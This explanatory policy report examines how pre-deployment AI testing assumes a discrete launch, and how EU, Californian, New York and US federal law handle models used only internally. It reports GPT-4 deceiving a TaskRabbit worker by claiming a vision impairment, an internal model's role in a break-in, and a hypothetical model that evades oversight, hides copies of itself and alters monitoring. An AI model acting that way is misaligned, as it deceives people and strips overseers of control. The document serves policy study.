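# The discrete-release assumption in pre-deployment AI testing

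## What pre-deployment testing is and what it assumes about release

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its developer makes it available to outside users. Company staff, hired specialists and government institutes test, for example, whether the model can break into computer systems, help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or act for long stretches without human control. Their results inform a decision at the release gate, the point at which a model must pass its tests before the developer may release it.

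The discrete-release assumption is that a model has an identifiable launch and that its risks begin then. A test at launch covers those risks only if this is true. People rarely state the assumption outright, but it shows in the wording of commitments and the dates of tests. Whether it is true depends on what happens to a model before and after its launch.

### The life of a model

The first stage in building a large language model is pre-training, in which a neural network learns to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. This produces a set of weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, so "the model" is a series of slightly different versions from the start.

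Later training turns this raw predictor into something that people can use. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the method used for GPT-4, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer. Developers also train the model at this stage to refuse dangerous requests. Refusal training is one kind of safeguard, a term that also covers filters, monitoring and rules about who gets access. OpenAI dated the end of GPT-4's training to August 2022, but it kept improving the model for months afterwards and ran its own attack tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023.

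Employees of the company that built a model may use it for real work, such as writing code or running experiments, well before the public sees it. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write that the most advanced systems are often used internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases.

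The next stage is limited access, in which the developer opens the model to a chosen outside group, such as safety testers, a government institute, or perhaps some customers. Public release opens the model to anyone who signs up, usually through an app or a programming interface (API), while the weights stay on machines that the developer controls. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, and cannot take them back.

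After launch, the developer may update the model by swapping in a new checkpoint, loosening or tightening the safeguards, or connecting it to web search. The developer retires the model when it stops offering it. The weights may still exist after that, on the developer's servers or, if the developer published them, on the computers of anyone who downloaded them.

In practice these stages overlap, since staff can use one checkpoint while training continues on the next. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to the safety policies of leading developers, lists five important stages: continued training, small-scale deployment (such as internal use), large-scale deployment (such as public release through an API), the addition of tools or internet access, and irreversible deployment (such as open-sourcing). Of these, only large-scale and irreversible deployment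 look much like a launch.

### What a dangerous-capability test measures

A test of this kind starts from a pathway to harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. Evaluators identify the model ability that would most help an attacker, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw, and then set tasks that require it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes such work. To test hacking, the institute makes heavy use of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find an item hidden in a target computer system and a program can score the result automatically. It also uses question sets that a second model grades against an expert's marking scheme, and red teaming, in which specialists probe the model much as an attacker would. The most laborious method is the uplift study, which compares people who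 have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

OpenAI's testers did something close to an uplift study on GPT-4. They put questions about unconventional weapons to both the model and ordinary search engines, and found that the model sometimes saved several hours of research with no loss of accuracy. Its answers tended to be vague or wrong when they asked for multi-step technical instructions.

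Any score depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. They reword their prompts, retrain the model on similar tasks, find ways round its safeguards and add scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools, memory, planning steps or other agents. The AI Security Institute conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to bring out as much as a determined user could. A high score is good evidence that a model has an ability, provided that the testers did not tune their methods on the same tasks they scored. A low score is weaker evidence that the ability is absent, because it shows only that these testers did not bring it out with the methods and time they had. That time is often short. The institute estimates that a light automated round takes one to two weeks, including the report, while full red teaming and human studies can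 take several weeks, which is hard to fit in before a launch date.

The response to a test result depends on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, that signal a potentially severe risk and should trigger some action. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies apply these thresholds differently. Under Meta's 2025 framework, reaching a threshold would lead to a decision to withhold the model or stop developing it. Anthropic and OpenAI used a series of thresholds, each requiring stricter safeguards and security than the last. Companies also often leave out a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, safeguards that fail and abilities that improve after the assessment.

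Tests just before release help a company decide whether to release the model, release it with more safeguards or to fewer people, or hold it back. Tests at other times inform other decisions. The UK government suggested that tests on predecessor models could inform a risk assessment before training starts, tests during training could inform a decision to pause or adjust it, and tests after release could lead a company to restrict access or roll the model back.

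### How the practice arose

Pre-deployment testing took its present shape in 2023, beginning with GPT-4. OpenAI engaged more than fifty outside experts, in fields from chemistry to nuclear risk, to probe early versions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself to new machines and gather resources on its own. ARC put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server and hiring a human through the errand service TaskRabbit. In the best-known episode, the hired worker asked whether the requester was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. Overall, though, ARC found in preliminary assessments that the model was ineffective at replicating itself,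 acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

OpenAI published the limits of this exercise in the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and never had access to the final version. That version could handle longer texts and sometimes solved problems better, and both improvements were relevant to what had limited the earlier versions. ARC had tested only weaker versions, so the reassurance about the GPT-4 that the public received was an untested inference, though it may well have been right.

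In July 2023 several leading companies made voluntary commitments to the US government, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They accepted a duty to make sure that products are safe before introducing them to the public, and they promised internal and external red teaming "for all major public releases of new models within scope", which meant models more powerful overall than any then on the market. They also promised to publish safety reports for significant public releases. The commitments covered one risk that arises before release, which is that hackers or disloyal insiders could gain access to unreleased weights. The companies promised to secure the weights and limit access to them, but the text required no testing for this risk.

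British officials took a wider view three months later, in guidance published on 27 October 2023. They wrote that "even just developing a high-risk system may lead to harm" if the system leaks, is stolen, or causes harm during internal deployment. They called for evaluations before, during and after training and again after deployment, with a fresh risk assessment when a model gains tools or undergoes substantial further training. For some models, they suggested security measures before even internal use. The government presented these measures as options for companies and said it did not intend to mandate them. Still, the gaps in testing only at launch had been documented within a year of GPT-4's release.

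Days afterwards, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union met the heads of the main AI companies at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. According to the chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), they agreed on the need to assess new models before and after deployment. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, at the summit. The institute's first milestone was to have its evaluations ready for the next generation of models, including those due out the following year. It went on to test models before and after release. It wrote that "a more sophisticated approach" would test models regularly throughout their lives, with further rounds after major system changes and after outside advances.

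Access is probably one reason why testing came to focus on the launch. Shortly before release, a company has a nearly finished model to share and can still change its release decision. Sharing is largely voluntary in Britain and the United States, though some jurisdictions now have binding rules. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised another voluntary framework in August 2026, for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. Access can also depend on politics. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, but reversed that request in October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The institute's American counterpart is now the Center for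 Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its reports on models, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### Four claims inside the assumption

The discrete-release assumption combines four claims about the world. They are easier to examine separately because evidence could disprove any one of them without disproving the others.

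1. There is an identifiable launch. Somebody outside the company could put a date on the moment when the model passes from development into use. The claim fails if developers put models to serious work without any such event, or if training continues during use so that no version is ever final.

2. Little harm is possible before the launch. One well-documented case of serious harm from a model still in training, in testing or in internal use would refute this, and so would the theft of dangerous weights that a company had never released. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI is a candidate.

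3. The thing tested is the thing later used. To refute this, an investigator would have to show that the model in service differs from the one the evaluators had, in its weights, its safeguards or its settings, and that the difference matters to the result. OpenAI's own account of ARC's work meets the first half of that standard.

4. The model's abilities stay roughly fixed afterwards. Here the weights do not change, but the tools, the computing power and the users' skill around them do. A small gain would leave the claim standing. A finding that the same weights cross a danger threshold once they have better scaffolding, after falling short of it in the release test, would not.

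If one of these claims is false, only the assurance that depends on it is lost. For example, if models can do serious harm before launch, a release test still protects the public from a bad release, but it does not protect people exposed earlier. One claim can also fail while others hold. A developer who publishes a model's weights creates a clear launch and gives evaluators a fixed model to test, but gives up all control over what people later build around it.

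### A vocabulary for assumptions that may fail

Planners in other fields have long worked with such assumptions. At the end of the Cold War, RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for the US Army called assumption-based planning, because extrapolating from trends no longer gave a believable picture of the future. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, defined an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's plans or operations. They called it important if its negation would force significant changes in those plans or operations. Dewar (2002), in a book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, replaced "important" with the clearer term "load-bearing". Army doctrine of the time assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective, which was load-bearing because the doctrine was in serious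 trouble if they were not. It also assumed that the Army would fight alongside allies, which was not load-bearing because the plans would have stayed the same without them. For a release test, a load-bearing assumption is that evaluators have the same version that users will get.

An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could overturn it within the planning horizon, the furthest date the plan covers. Dewar and colleagues pointed out that without a horizon, every assumption is vulnerable. By that reasoning, every assumption behind a test result with no expiry date is vulnerable.

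A signpost is an event or threshold that shows that such an assumption is failing. The RAND team wanted signposts to be unambiguous and immune to deliberate deception. For a release test, a usable signpost would be a mismatch between the digital fingerprints of the weights that evaluators tested and the weights now in service. An entry in the developer's change log would be less useful, because the developer writes the log.

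Shaping actions help to keep an assumption true, and hedging actions prepare for its failure. Dewar gave the example of someone with a dinner date and an unreliable car, who could shape by having the car repaired or hedge by arranging beforehand to borrow a neighbour's. For a release test, a developer could shape events by agreeing to freeze the weights and safeguards from the start of the test until launch. It could hedge by keeping an earlier model ready to restore if the new one proved dangerous. The method has not been proven effective. The RAND team offered no such proof and judged the method by whether planners found it useful.

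Its most useful part here may be the advice on finding unwritten assumptions, which are the hardest to find. The analyst has to weigh evidence about where a plan relies on the assumption, how the plan would suffer if the assumption failed, and whether the planners ever discussed what to do in that case. The 2023 White House commitments can be examined this way. They call for red teaming and safety reports only when a model is publicly released, so a company that kept a powerful model for its own staff would not have to do either. For such a model, the commitments cover only the security of the weights. They do prepare for problems after launch, by offering bounties to people who find flaws that red teaming missed. The commitments therefore depend most on the assumption that a model can do little harm before launch.

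## Finding the event that triggers a legal duty to test

The 2023 White House commitments applied to "major public releases", so a company could tell when it had to test. Under binding laws, a duty similarly begins when a company does a particular thing with a model, such as placing it on the market, putting it into service, deploying it or using it internally. A reader can usually tell from the verb a law uses, and how the law defines it, whether the law depends on the discrete-release assumption.

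Five steps will get an analyst through most texts:

1. Find the verb that starts the duty. A law may have several, each with its own duty attached.
2. Look up how the law defines that verb, because everyday meaning is a poor guide. Engineers talk of "internal deployment", but in Californian law a company deploys a model only when it gives a third party access.
3. Read the research exemption and note when it ends. If it ends at the first real use, the law covers internal use. If it ends at the first sale, the law does not.
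4. Find the rule for models that change. It may list events that call for a new assessment, set a calendar interval, or be missing altogether.
5. Find out who decides that a change is material, meaning large enough that nobody should rely on the earlier test results. If the developer decides, the rule is only as strict as the developer makes it.

Suppose a company begins training a very powerful model in January, lets its engineers write code with it from April, and releases it to the public in September. The company also trains a second, equally powerful model that it never releases.

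### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A regulation amending the Act came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. It did not change the trigger or the research exemptions in Article 2, according to the amended text in the Institute's *Article 2*.

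That article applies the Act to a company that places an AI system on the market or puts one into service, but for a general-purpose model it lists only placing on the market. A model here is the trained network, and a system is the model together with the interface and other parts that make it usable. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "placing on the market" as making a system or model available on the EU market for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Its definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A company's own use can therefore bring a system under the Act, but the plain wording does not extend this to a model.

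Three provisions exempt research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

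These exemptions matter less than they seem to for the model due out in September. The Act puts extra duties on models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, and presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) date a model's life from the start of the large pre-training run. Providers must assess risks throughout that life, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Companies allocate computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate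 the total before the run starts. The company in the example would have to give notice around January, about eight months before launch.

The company's other duties before September are less clear. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, the duties for models begin once a model is on the market. The Commission had promised to clarify how they apply during development, but its guidelines contain no significant explanation of this, according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Orrick.

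The rule for changed models depends on who makes the change. If the provider does, the Commission treats every later version as the same model, before and after launch. A company therefore cannot shed its duties by renaming a new version, but the new version does not count as a new launch that requires its own test either, so any testing of it depends on the continuous assessment. If a different company makes the change, it becomes the provider of the modified model only when the change significantly alters the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough threshold is whether the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 2 × 10²⁵. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may reach this level at present. Because the threshold is based on compute, a modification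 that removed a model's safeguards but used little compute would normally fall below it.

Most of the detail on reassessment is in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a comparison of European and American rules by Kwon and Casper at MIT, lists the events that call for a new evaluation under the Code: changes in the computing power used to train or run the model, or in its "affordances", meaning its tools and permissions. The provider must also update its report on a model when the model's abilities change materially. But the provider decides what is material, and it has to act only when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its earlier safety case. Kwon and Casper point out that many small changes could add up to a large one without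 prompting a reassessment, if the provider calls each of them immaterial. The Act's separate rule on "substantial modification" applies to high-risk systems and excludes changes that the provider planned for in its first assessment.

### Whether the Act covers a model that nobody sells

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the second model in the example, which never goes on the market. The question became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in (Andrš, 2026). In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Andrš argues that companies cannot assume that a model kept in-house is outside the Act.

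The law firm Weil, by contrast, writes in *Are you a GPAI model provider* that the Act generally does not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. The firm relies on Recital 97, which exempts a company's use of its own model for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights.

Those conditions take away much of the exemption. Kwon and Casper report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. A model that writes most of the code behind a commercial product is arguably essential to it, and under the Commission's guidelines such use counts as placing the model on the market. Under a further sentence of the recital, which appears in full in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97*, models with systemic risk "should always be subject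 to the relevant obligations". That sentence directly follows the internal-use exemption, so legislators probably did not intend the exemption to cover the most powerful models.

In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) sets out a detailed case that the Act covers models deployed only inside the company that built them. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Pistillo observes that companies rarely use a bare model for serious work. They connect it to tools and data, which makes it part of a system. Using that system in-house counts as putting it into service, because the Act's definition of the term includes a provider's own use. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system of its own and puts that system into service. The duties for models would then apply even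 if no customer has ever had access to the model.

The argument is weakest in its reliance on a recital. For models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market, and Pistillo concedes that on the surface the text seems to settle the question against this argument. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but not to override them. Pistillo applies that rule in the same memorandum to reject a recital that would widen the research exemption, so an opponent could fairly apply it to the main argument too. Pistillo also argues that if the Act left out in-house general-purpose models, it would cover internal systems built on weaker models but miss those built on the strongest. This point has some force, although Pistillo notes that legislators may have accepted such an outcome, since they gave models lighter duties than systems.

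The research exemptions would not help most companies. Pistillo reads Article 2(6) as exempting a model only if scientific research is its sole purpose, both when the company builds it and when the company uses it. Kwon and Casper think this covers models that safety researchers build to study, but not the use of AI to speed up work on the next commercial model, which they class as product research. Article 2(8) exempts product research, but Pistillo thinks this exemption ends when internal use begins.

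"Own use" must also be in the Union, so an American developer that runs the second model on American servers for American staff has not put it into service there. Pistillo suggests that the Act could still apply, because it also covers a foreign system when someone uses its output in the Union, for example when a developer shares an internal system's research results with its European staff. A company could avoid this by keeping those results outside the Union.

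On balance, the Act seems to cover a systemic-risk model that a company uses in-house for real work in Europe. The Commission's guidelines repeat the recital's sentence about a provider's own systems, and the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The guidelines are not binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Until it does, the Act offers uncertain protection against risk from models that stay in-house, and weak protection when the work happens outside Europe.

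### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed that December. Kwon and Casper found the two laws' provisions on internal use nearly identical. Both laws define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, and a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model. If this were the only requirement, the laws would not cover the second model in the example.

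Large developers must also publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. They must send the state a confidential summary of those assessments every quarter. When they report a safety incident, they must note any connection with internal use. They must review their assessments when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

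Neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to how long or how much staff use the model, how many company systems it connects to, or how much the company relies on its output. Ten engineers who try a model for a week are probably not using it extensively, and a company that gives the model most of its coding probably is. A developer whose use grows from the first case to the second can pick the date in between when it became extensive. In the example, almost any month from April onwards might be defensible.

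Kwon and Casper treat this as a critical ambiguity about when internal use comes under regulation, but the clauses they set out suggest a narrower problem. The word "extensively" appears in the clause on reviewing assessments, while the clauses on quarterly summaries and incident reports apply to internal use without any such qualifier. Officials in Sacramento should therefore hear about the risks of the second model, but they could not establish the date by which the company should have reviewed it.

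The developer also sets the criteria for when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", though its framework must explain how it makes that decision. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change to it within 30 days, but this deadline doesn't apply to changes to the model. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a system in January and then fine-tunes it every day in February. By March the system's abilities may be quite different, yet the company doesn't have to disclose anything if each day's change is immaterial under its own criteria. The next quarterly summary might mention the difference, but it doesn't have to include the test data.

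The states differ more in how officials learn what developers are doing. New York requires large developers to register with an office of its Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew every two years. California has no register, but its law, unlike New York's, protects employees responsible for safety risks who report concerns. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York and 15 days in California. Both states shorten this to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In another state's text, such as Illinois's SB 315, the first things to check are whether it copies this definition of "deploy" and whether it quantifies internal use.

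### Federal policy in the United States, and Britain

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act shows why a bill's definition of "deploy" matters as much as its choice of that word. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill on the day SB 53 became law, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Every developer of advanced AI would have to give the Department of Energy its code, training data and model weights on request, whether or not it had released anything. But the bill's sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and "deploy" means giving access to someone "outside the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper conclude that the bill has no way to enforce its duties on a model that stays in-house. This is odd because the evaluations are supposed to look for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, and for loss of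 human control, both of which can happen without a public release.

The White House framework for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary, so developers have no legal duty to take part. According to Stanciuc, the framework came from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, and talks on the next steps were under way in early August. The tests are meant to take place before models reach the wider world, so even a willing developer might never submit an internal-only model like the one in the Hugging Face break-in.

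Three proposals in Congress go further, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a simple release gate by requiring approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

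Writing for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would not do this by itself, because a company needs no approval for a model it does not release. The SAFE AI draft comes closer, since evaluators who work inside a company could learn of a model before anyone outside does.

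Britain still relies on developers' cooperation, as it did in its 2023 guidance. The AI Security Institute can test a model at any stage of its life, which is better than testing only before release, but it generally needs the developer's agreement.

### Three gaps in the texts

Kwon and Casper make three general criticisms of the EU and American texts. It is often unclear whether the texts cover internal use. Their compliance rules suit a model that stays the same between assessments, but internal models change continuously. Regulators also cannot find out for themselves which internal models exist or what those models can do.

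Uncertainty about coverage is greatest in the EU, where the answer could determine whether a company has any duties. In California and New York, it mostly affects the timing of one review. The federal Risk Evaluation Act is fairly clear by comparison. It would cover many in-house models but fail to enforce the duty.

The criticism about changing models applies best to the American texts, which use quarterly and yearly intervals. It applies less well to the EU, and Kwon and Casper acknowledge that the Code's list of events deals with continuous change more directly than a calendar can. In both the EU and the two states, the developer judges its own changes.

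The lack of information is the hardest of these problems to solve by redrafting. Kwon and Casper point out that under the Risk Evaluation Act, officials may demand a company's weights and code, but they must first know that the company has a model worth asking about. A purely internal model produces no user reports, press coverage or outside research that would alert them. New York's register solves part of this problem by identifying the developers, but it doesn't show which models they run. The EU's notification rule, which Kwon and Casper don't mention, is also a partial solution, because under it the Commission should learn of a very large model before its training is complete.

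That rule binds only a "provider", however, and a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market. The company's duty to tell the Commission about the second model in the example therefore depends on whether a model that nobody sells can count as placed on the market, which is disputed. Its duty to submit the detailed model reports that the Code requires depends on the same question. Kwon and Casper write that regulators will mostly not receive these reports for internal models, because a company must submit them only when it places a model on the market. Yet they also accept Pistillo's argument that most in-house models count as placed on the market once they are part of a working system. If that argument is right, companies must submit reports for those models too, and the EU's information gap is smaller than Kwon and Casper suggest.

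### Why legislators chose release

EU legislators explained in Recital 25, which the Future of Life Institute reprints, that they wanted to support innovation, respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research and development. They applied this reasoning to product research as well as pure science, up to the point where a system or model enters service or goes on the market. The vocabulary came from product law, and the Commission's guidelines refer readers to the Blue Guide, its general handbook on EU product rules, for the meaning of "placing on the market". Kwon and Casper see the same influence of product law in the American texts, which treat development and deployment as separate phases and assume that most risk comes from outside use.

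Release is also a practical trigger because it is public, so a company and a regulator can usually agree on when it happened. No comparable event marks the move from trying out a model to relying on it. Kwon and Casper accept that a badly chosen trigger could burden legitimate research and that developers have trade secrets to protect. But other industries show that oversight can start earlier. American drug companies must submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities. The argument from scientific freedom is strong for a laboratory experiment but much weaker for a model that runs part of a company's business.

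Kwon and Casper suggest two other kinds of trigger. A law could require an assessment when a company relies on a model's work, when the model can reach sensitive infrastructure, or when it runs with reduced safeguards. These triggers would follow the risk closely, but regulators would depend on companies to report the facts. Alternatively, a law could require an assessment once a company has used a set amount of computing power to run a model. Officials could check that more easily, and it would give "extensively" a clear meaning, although a heavily used model is not always a dangerous one.

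| Law, bill or policy | Event that starts the duty | Internal use | Changed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (enforceable since August 2026) | Placing a model on the EU market; the provider must give notice earlier if it expects training to exceed 10²⁵ operations | Disputed for models that nobody sells | Continuous assessment of one model throughout its life; the provider judges what is material |
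| California SB 53 (law since September 2025) | Giving a third party access; separate duties for internal use | Quarterly summaries, and a review tied to "extensive" use, which the law does not define | The developer sets its own criteria |
| New York RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | As in California, plus registration before development in the state | As in California | As in California |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposal) | Developing advanced AI, for the duty to hand over materials; outside access, for the ban | Covered on paper, with no means of enforcement | Yearly updates to Congress; the bill treats deployment as a single event |
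| US federal cyber tests (framework complete in August 2026) | None; companies may volunteer models before release | No duty | No duty |
| British testing | None; largely by agreement, at any stage | By agreement | By agreement |

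## Checking for risk from models used only inside the company

The gaps in these laws matter only if a model can do serious harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. In the example above, a test at launch would miss up to five months of the first model's internal use, and the second model never launches. To judge the risk, an analyst needs to know how harm could occur and what the company checked before its staff began to rely on the model.

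### How harm can arise without a release

Two works from 2025 describe most of the mechanisms. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* is a short January essay by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues published in April for Apollo Research, gives a much longer account.

The version that staff use may have weaker safeguards than the public version. Developers can use a model internally at any stage of its safety training, and their researchers also experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Stix and colleagues expect some pressure to keep internal safeguards light, because they often make a model less capable. A test of the public version would miss whatever the less restricted version did for staff in the months before, but evaluators can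 still detect the underlying ability if they also test a helpful-only version. Anthropic did this for chemical and biological weapons with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills that it kept from general release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company ran automated tests on several checkpoints and a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score from any of them. An analyst can ask for a list of the internal version's safeguards and compare it with the list in the system card.

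Staff may also give a model permissions that no customer would. Permission to read might let it see the company's code, unpublished research and security arrangements. Permission to write lets it produce code for training its successor, and permission to execute lets it put that code into the company's systems or start jobs on large computing clusters. In 2025, Stix and colleagues found no public evidence of which permissions companies granted. Anthropic has since written that its staff often gave Mythos Preview wider permissions than earlier models, with less frequent human involvement, because it had proved so reliable. A reliable model can therefore end up with permissions that make its rare failures more damaging. A launch test on an isolated computer may reveal a tendency to work around obstacles, but not what the model could reach with an employee's credentials.

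One of the most valuable internal jobs for a model is helping to build the next one. It can write training code and run experiments to produce a more capable model, which then takes over the same work. Claude already leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to Hobbhahn (2026) in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*. If the model doing this work has a hidden flaw, or secretly works against its developers, it could pass the flaw on or weaken the tests that should find it. A launch test of the new model might detect an inherited flaw, but by then the older model may have been at work for months. If the company never released the older model, it may never have had a release test.

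A company can end the risk from a public service by shutting it down, and it can tell staff to stop using a model, but neither step prevents theft. METR points out that once a model is trained, a thief can take its weights for as long as the company keeps them. A launch test helps only indirectly, by showing how dangerous the stolen model would be and therefore how well the company should have guarded it since training. To assess the security itself, an analyst has to ask who could copy the weights and when the current protections began.

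Employees could also misuse a model, for personal gain or out of ideology. Stix and colleagues describe an insider who alters the next model's training data so that it and its successors stay loyal to that person. More simply, an insider could edit the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each request, to tell the model to put the insider's interests first. A launch test comes too late to stop earlier misuse, and evaluators would probably never see a system prompt that only staff used. They might discover a planted loyalty, but only if they thought to look for one. Usage logs are better evidence, as long as the people they record cannot edit them.

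### The arguments for acting before launch

In its essay, METR argues that testing cars for crash safety and toys for choking hazards before sale is early enough, because the main danger is to customers, who don't have the product yet. But a powerful AI model can endanger people who have never used it, even while it is still on the developer's own machines. METR compares such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which require researchers and developers to take strong security measures long before deployment.

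METR called pre-release tests probably necessary and credited them with preventing harms such as cybercrime by outside users, but it thought other measures were far more neglected. It wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training and to avoid building one that their safeguards could not handle. At a minimum, it wanted them to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It also wanted them to secure the weights, monitor what staff and AI agents do, publish their policies for managing these risks and protect whistleblowers.

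Part of the essay is about what the public is entitled to know. If people know that image generators can produce convincing fake photographs, they can be suspicious of photographs even before the generators go on sale. That is a reason for disclosure whether or not a test would have prevented any harm. The essay is less useful for setting priorities, because it does not estimate how likely theft, insider misuse or a misbehaving model is.

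Stix and colleagues describe two scenarios in more detail, the first of which is loss of control. A company gives a model the broad task of improving AI research, and the model cuts the cost of training to a third. The developers are impressed and give it more computing power and independence. It runs into obstacles, such as ethics reviews, legal questions and people who want to change its goal. When it quietly gets around one of these, its work goes better, and that success reinforces the behaviour. Over time the model comes to routinely seek resources and avoid oversight. It might hide copies of itself or alter the monitoring systems, and by the time anyone notices, the company may be unable to remove it.

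Stix and colleagues illustrate the possible speed with a rough calculation. Suppose that better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, and that an internal model raises this factor to nine. Since the square root of nine is three, the company would then make a year's progress in six months. They call this a tripling of the rate of progress, but by their own formula the rate doubles. A true tripling would raise the yearly factor to 27 and fit a year's progress into four months. Either way, the calculation assumes a very capable research model, but it illustrates how little time would be left to check each new model before the next one replaced it.

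In the second scenario, the danger comes from a small group inside a company who use a rapidly improving model to gain economic or political power. If the improvement comes from software alone, the company needs no new data centres, so outsiders lose one of their usual warning signs. Governments might come to depend on the company for strategic work. In the extreme case, an executive and a few trusted researchers use the model to carry out a coup, which would traditionally need many human accomplices. A launch test is almost no help here, because the danger depends on who controls the model and what they want, and a well-behaved model might serve them just as well as a badly behaved one.

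Both scenarios are hypothetical, and Stix and colleagues call their account of internal systems speculative because outsiders can see so little of them. Their recommendations don't depend on either scenario being likely. They want companies to test for scheming before internal use, give staff different levels of access according to need, and set up a board and a team to oversee internal use. They also want companies to write a system card before internal use, share it with selected staff and government agencies, and agree on emergency plans with governments.

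### The case for lighter rules on internal use

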